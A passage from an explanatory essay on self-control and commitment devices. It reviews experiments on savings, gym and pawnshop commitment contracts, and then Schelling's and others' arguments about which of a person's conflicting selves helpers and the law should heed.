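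This average includes both clients who completed their plans and the 55 percent who defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Bad luck probably doesn't explain most of the defaults, because it would have struck at all stages of the plans, and most clients either finished or stopped right after the opening deposit. John thinks that many had chosen penalties too small to restrain them. Suppose that skipping the deposits will be worth 200 pesos to the acting self. A penalty of 250 would prevent it, and the client would never have to pay. But a client who expects skipping to be worth only 100 will think a penalty of 150 is enough. He will skip the deposits anyway and lose the 150, so he would have done better not to sign.

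On this account, people who only partly recognize their weakness are most at risk. A wholly naive person sees no reason to sign, and a sophisticated one chooses an adequate penalty or stays away. John's data fit this pattern. For a given degree of time inconsistency, people who were more aware of their problem were less likely to open the account, but the more aware people who opened it chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

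### What signing reveals

Economists had usually taken the demand for commitment as proof of self-knowledge, since only people who foresee temptation have a reason to accept a penalty. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this reasoning in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest.

Gym members in one experiment chose between $80 outright and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more than the other, but 49 percent took it. (With a target of 8 visits, 64 percent did, and with 16 visits, 32 percent did.) When the researchers imposed the condition at random, it added 3.5 visits among members who had wanted it and 4.0 among those who had not.

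The researchers then offered the same members $80 on the condition that they go to the gym *fewer* than 12 times. About three in ten accepted, including nearly half of those who had just accepted the offer to go more often. Nobody can be using both contracts for self-control. Members do not seem to have confused the two offers, since those who expected to go often gave themselves a good chance of meeting the first condition and a poor chance of meeting the second. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people misjudge what such a contract is worth to them, or tend to say yes to whatever a researcher offers.

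Even random mistakes can make demand for commitment look strong. Suppose that 5 percent of people want a commitment contract and that everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly. Then 4.5 percent of people will want the contract and sign it, and another 9.5 percent will sign it by mistake. About two-thirds of the 14 percent who sign will not want the contract.

Self-knowledge could even reduce demand for commitment contracts. Carrera and colleagues showed some gym members their past attendance and told them that people in an earlier round had overestimated their future visits by about one a week. These members made more realistic forecasts, and fewer took the contracts to go more often. This makes sense if the future is uncertain, because a person who knows he may well miss the target can see that he may lose the $80.

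The members did have some self-knowledge, which the researchers measured separately. A person who expects to go to the gym 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If he values it at more than that, he is willing to pay for a push to go more often. On average, members would pay $1.78 for each extra visit by their later selves, and information about past overestimates raised this amount. But the amount had little to do with who signed the contracts. If the earlier self is the right judge, the average signer of the 12-visit contract ended up worse off by the equivalent of $18.69. So a person's willingness to sign a contract is poor evidence of self-knowledge, and the contract may not do him good even if it changes his behavior.

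### The commitment puzzle

Outside experiments, few people buy commitment for its own sake. Laibson could name only a few products designed for it, including software that blocks the web and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. Even in experiments, people who agree to be bound will rarely pay for it. Yet people often join institutions that bind them. Colleges impose attendance rules, pop quizzes and laptop bans, and employers impose deadlines and progress reports. These institutions seldom mention such rules when they recruit. Laibson calls this combination the commitment puzzle.

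His solution does not require people to know their own weakness. Suppose job seekers choose an employer by how well its past workers have done. A firm that uses deadlines gets more work out of people who would otherwise put it off, and competition leads it to pay them more. Applicants join for the high pay, even if they don't believe they need the deadlines. Advertising the deadlines might drive away applicants who expect to work hard anyway.

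Laibson names Frank Schilbach's experiment on heavy drinking as a notable exception to the rule that people won't pay to bind themselves. Schilbach let drinkers choose between an unconditional payment and one that depended on passing an alcohol test. According to John's review of such studies, 49 percent chose the conditional payment when it cost them nothing, and 32 percent did when they had to give up money for it. Their willingness to give up money makes the choice harder to dismiss as politeness toward the researcher, although some may still have chosen by mistake.

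Laibson's solution also depends on the institution doing well when its customers or workers do. Pawnshops, however, can earn more when their borrowers default. According to DiTraglia and colleagues, a lender under a typical contract in Mexico City earns 43 percent of the loan if the borrower defaults, but at most 22.5 percent if he repays. They estimate that compulsory instalments would cut the lender's profit per borrower by 12 to 19 percent, and no pawnshop in the city offered contracts with such instalments outside their experiment.

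## Which self other people and the law should heed

Compulsory instalments made most pawnshop borrowers better off by a simple measure, the cost of getting their gold back. Often no such measure exists because the two selves want different kinds of things, so a friend who wants to help must decide which self to help.

### Ahab and the pain button

Schelling opened his Michigan lectures with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith approaches his bunk with a red-hot iron to cauterize the stump. Ahab begs him not to, but three sailors hold Ahab down while the blacksmith does it. When the story resumes, Ahab shows no regret and bears the men no grudge.

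Schelling chose the scene because he thought it was an easy case. Yet the usual excuses for overruling someone don't apply to Ahab. A man who won't get out of bed isn't fully alert, and a man elated by good news may give away money he needs. Someone freezing to death in the woods may be too drowsy to feel the cold, so a passer-by should ignore his order to go away. But Ahab was wide awake and knew what an untreated wound would do to him. Until the iron touched him, he probably understood the stakes better than anyone watching.

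Schelling came to doubt even some of the ordinary cases. He noticed that he wrote about getting up only when he was awake, so no one spoke for the self that might prefer to stay in bed. Bystanders also have their own interest in other people being sober, punctual and even-tempered.

When Schelling returned to Ahab, he no longer found the case easy. He had assumed that in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards, but now he wondered what that would prove. If someone hurts one person to save another, the saved person's thanks don't show that it was right. Schelling's own choice of the iron doesn't prove much either, because nobody was about to burn him. He imagined recovering, thanking his rescuers and then hearing that his other leg was infected. He wondered whether he would take back his thanks, for fear that they would think he wanted the iron again.

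Most economists believe that nobody can measure whether one person's pleasure outweighs another's pain. Schelling concluded that he could no more weigh an hour of agony against the rest of his own life than he could weigh one person's agony against another's life. He thought people make such choices by taking sides, and he sided with the Ahab who wants to live. Whenever he tried to weigh the pain fairly, he felt himself giving in to it, so he stopped trying.

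The comparison with two people is inexact because Ahab eventually lives through both the pain and the recovery. That would make him a better judge than any outsider if he remembered the pain accurately, but Schelling had remarked in 1980 that memories of pain are notoriously unreliable.

In the same 1980 essay, Schelling had been more confident about an invented case. A person suffers intense pain for five minutes. He can then stop it by banging his fist on a button, but if he does, the pain returns every day until he endures thirty minutes straight. Schelling thought that many people, possibly most, would never get through the extra 25 minutes. Schelling himself would want a friend to disconnect the button and would thank the friend afterwards. He also expected, or at least hoped, that he would disconnect it himself mid-session if he could.

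His later doubts about thanks apply here too, but the argument for overruling the person in this case doesn't depend on thanks. Both choices involve the same kind of pain, and by the sixth day the person who keeps pressing the button has suffered the full thirty minutes with no end in sight. Even while in pain, he may want to lose the button. So there is a strong case for overruling someone who would otherwise suffer far more of the pain he is trying to escape. That does not settle whether the sailors were right, because Ahab was trading pain against years of life, and at that moment he wanted only for the blacksmith to stop.

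### The search for an authentic self

A helper would not have to take sides if one of the selves were authentic, meaning that its wishes counted as the person's own. Jon Elster saw a reason to regard the self that wants to stop drinking as authentic. It typically foresees what the drinking self will do and makes arrangements against it, whereas the drinking self, he thought, attends only to the present occasion and relies at most on short-term deception.

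Schelling observed that the "flesh" often seems as ingenious at getting around precautions as the "spirit" is at devising them. The economist Cowen (1991) developed this point in *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, crediting Schelling's 1984 lecture to the American Economic Association with recognizing that impulsive selves may act strategically. Cowen's best example comes from Robert Merton's study of a radio appeal for American war bonds during the Second World War. Some listeners telephoned at once to commit themselves to buying a bond before they had second thoughts.

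Cowen also imagines a drinker who takes a job that keeps him on call at weekends, which makes alcohol-free camping trips harder to take. This example is weaker, since people accept such jobs for many reasons and nothing the drinker does would reveal a hidden plan. Cowen acknowledges that he relies on argument and anecdote. Elster claimed only that planning selves are typically the more strategic ones, so the bond buyers don't refute him. But they are a problem for his criterion that the self that binds the other is the authentic one, because it implies that the listeners' brief surge of patriotism was more authentic than their usual caution.

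Skill at planning also seems a poor reason to give a self authority. Schelling noted that some girls with anorexia learn to control their food intake by vomiting and then cannot stop. Few people would side with the dieting self merely because it planned ahead.

Cowen argues that many people need "self-liberation", or freedom from excessive self-control. His extreme example is the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who ordered his servant to wake him at five every morning and not let him sleep on, however hard he pleaded. Kant regulated even his daily walk so that he would neither sweat nor breathe through his mouth. Kant's biographer thought that the rules eventually came to control him. Cowen thinks that mental health requires a balance between rules and impulses, and that occasionally cheating on a diet may keep a person from giving it up entirely. He also repeats the legal scholar Richard Burt's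 example of a person who stops scratching his face by keeping his hands occupied, and then develops an uncontrollable facial tic.

These examples undermine the assumption that more self-control is always better, but they don't provide a better test for deciding which self to heed. Kant was proud of his regime and boasted that in thirty years his servant had never had to wake him twice. Anyone who says the rules had too much power over him is siding with a self that Kant himself did not side with.

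In *Are We One Self or Multiple Selves?*, the federal judge Posner (1997) declined to rank the selves. He contrasted his view with that of Thaler and Shefrin, who side with the planner. Posner thought a person could also care too much about the future, for instance by turning down an exciting but risky job for a dull, secure one. He called Schelling's 1984 lecture the best introduction he knew to the economic version of the multiple-selves idea.

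Schelling suspected that it was a mistake to look for a test, because both selves can be authentic. He described a patient who begs at night to die, is relieved at midday that nobody took him seriously, and begs again the next night. The night self may be in agony that the day self has forgotten, or in a gloom that it does not realize will lift at dawn. Schelling compared the two to conjoined twins who must live or die together but do not share pain. If one pleads for life and the other for death, the problem is how to treat both fairly.

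Schelling also found that people's answers depended on how he described the conflict. When he described a person who strongly wished to live at one time and to die at another, people sided with life. But many real patients can be described as wanting death while dreading the act of dying. On that description, death resembles Ahab's operation, a brief horror that brings permanent relief, and the reasoning that favored the sailors also favors helping the patient to die.

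### Counting every self

Economists usually judge welfare by the preferences of the earliest self, who plans before any temptation arrives. The finding that the 12-visit gym contract left its average signer worse off depends on this standard. Critics call the standard arbitrary, and two of them, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, object to protecting the interests of "nonexistent former selves".

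Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, asked when the earliest self's plan would also meet a standard that counts every self. Under this standard, each self must judge, at its own date, that the person is better off with the plan than without commitment.

One of their examples is a tree that bears one piece of fruit a day. Suppose a piece is worth 1 if the person eats it the same day and 2 if he lets it ripen until the next. He multiplies all later enjoyment by 0.4, so tomorrow's ripe fruit is worth only 0.8 to him today, and he eats every piece unripe. Beforehand, though, he would have wanted all his later selves to wait.

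If the tree bears fruit on two days and the person can eat on three, he enjoys 1, 1 and 0 without commitment. Under the earliest self's plan he enjoys 0, 2 and 2. If each self ignores past days, the selves value the two outcomes as follows.

| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest self, before day 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Self on day 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Self on day 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
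| Self on day 3 | 0 | 2 |

Every self prefers commitment, even if the selves give some weight to past enjoyment. With only one piece of fruit and two days, the self on day 1 would lose from commitment, because it would give up 1 now for something worth 0.8. The second piece changes the result because the self on day 1 also gains when the self on day 2 is patient.

Caliendo and Findley show that commitment benefits every self in this kind of problem once the number of days passes a threshold. The threshold is three in this example, but six if ripening makes the fruit only a third better. When they replaced the tree with a cake that a person eats over several occasions, the threshold ranged from four to nine across a wide set of assumptions about how the person weighs the past and the future.

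The plan is still not every self's favorite, because on day 1 the person would most like to eat that day's fruit at once and bind only his later selves, which would be worth 1.8 to him. The proof also assumes that he foresees his own later choices and that his selves care about one another's enjoyment. If each self cared only about its own moment, any change would hurt at least one of them. So the result may justify restraining a smoker who faces the same choice every day and cares somewhat about his health even while he craves a cigarette. It does not help with Ahab's case, because he faces a single operation and has no later decisions from which his present self could gain.

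Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid judging what is good for a person by defining welfare directly in terms of what people choose. This gives a clear ranking when someone always chooses one option over another, but the smoker chooses differently before and during the temptation. Caliendo and Findley point out that in their examples, every self would choose commitment over the outcome without it, so a standard based on choice can endorse commitment there without favoring the earliest self. When the selves would choose differently, as Ahab's would, someone still has to decide which self to favor.

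### Why a promise to oneself has no legal force

American law, as Schelling described it in 1982, mostly did not distinguish one self from another. A guest at a weight-loss camp could make his payment conditional on the managers keeping him there, but they could not stop him from leaving, and he could not sue them afterwards for letting him go. A person also could not write a will that he was unable to change. He could join the Army, which would hold him to his enlistment, but only because the Army had its own interest in keeping him.

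Contracts exist so that other people can rely on what a person will do, and the law protects that reliance. A promise therefore needs someone to receive it, and that person can release the one who made it. A smoker who promises himself never to smoke again can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. Schelling called this kind of promise a "vow", a word he took from the legal scholar Charles Fried.

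Vows would also be difficult to enforce. A lender has a strong reason to sue a borrower who doesn't pay, but nobody has a reason to check whether a man did twenty push-ups before breakfast. The state could reward informers, but it would then be treating a broken vow much like a crime, and Schelling counted this as an objection to enforcing vows.

The law gives some indirect help with self-command. It may require a waiting period, or let officials issue marriage licences only during the day. Such rules work like Schelling's three-hour delay on cigarettes. On suicide, the law openly favoured the self that wanted to live by forbidding anyone to help a person die. Someone who feared his own suicidal impulses could welcome this ban, but it also denied help to people who wanted to die and could not do it alone.

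### What the law might enforce

Schelling saw a gap here and imagined ways to fill it. People could become voluntary outlaws by irreversibly choosing never to buy a drink again, and anyone who served them would commit an offence. (Some American states have since let people put themselves on lists that bar them from casinos or buying guns.) A person could also give the police a permanent warrant to search his home for whatever he had renounced, or accept licence plates that allowed any officer to stop him and test for alcohol.

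Schelling also proposed contracts from which the signer could not release the other party. A smoker might authorize a clinic to lock him up for thirty days. If he screamed to get out, officials would have to find out why. Once satisfied that he only wanted cigarettes, they would certify that the clinic was merely enforcing the contract, and nobody would need to respond to further screams.

One proposal of this kind was receiving serious legal attention at the time. It would let a psychiatric patient authorize a psychiatrist in advance to commit him for treatment during a later episode, even if he then refused. Schelling called this in some ways the epitome of his subject, but also an extreme method because it meant incarceration. He relied on Rebecca Dresser's analysis, which showed that the arrangement that seemed best for such patients could conflict with wider constitutional principles,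 including the right to travel and the ban on involuntary servitude.

One danger is that the wrong self will make the first vow. If the law enforces vows regardless of which self made them, Mr. Hyde can oblige Dr. Jekyll to keep a supply of the drink that turns him into Hyde. Judges or legislators could limit enforcement to the vows of an approved self, but they would have to decide which self that is.

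Circumstances can also change. A smoker who has arranged to pay a forfeit for every lapse may learn that he is terminally ill and might as well smoke. Someone who gave up his driving licence may need to drive in an emergency. The law would have to release such people from their commitments, but the tempted self could exploit any exception made for them.

Schelling thought the strongest objection to enforcing "voluntary" vows was that other people might coerce them. A Los Angeles judge had offered probation instead of six months in custody to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilization. Employers, parole boards and spouses could make similar demands once the law enforced such promises. If couples could renounce divorce for ever when they applied for a marriage licence, others would doubt that they had done so freely. Improving the contracts would hardly answer this objection,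 because people can be pressed into binding vows only if the law lets them make such vows.

Schelling did not endorse a general right to make binding vows, but he did not think the dangers were great enough to rule it out. He favored cautious experiments and expected that settling on a reasonable legal philosophy might take generations. He tended to think the dangers were smallest where the government did not have to enforce the vows.

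Promises about death are the hardest to judge. In 1980 Schelling imagined asking a friend to make sure he died if certain things happened to him, and to ignore any later change of mind. When the time came, he might plead to live, and the friend would have to decide whether this was "the moment of truth or the moment of derangement". He also imagined a brain implant that would automatically kill its owner after a sufficiently disabling stroke. He guessed that many people would want one, but that fewer would want one they had to activate themselves after the stroke.

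A surgeon faces a milder version of this dilemma when a patient who cannot have anesthesia signs a request that the operation continue whatever he says later. Schelling expected the surgeon to comply, confident that the self who signed would be back in charge and grateful once the pain had passed. After a death, no later self can thank the helper or complain. The patient also cannot easily find an impartial adviser, because anyone close enough to ask probably has a selfish interest in whether he lives or dies.
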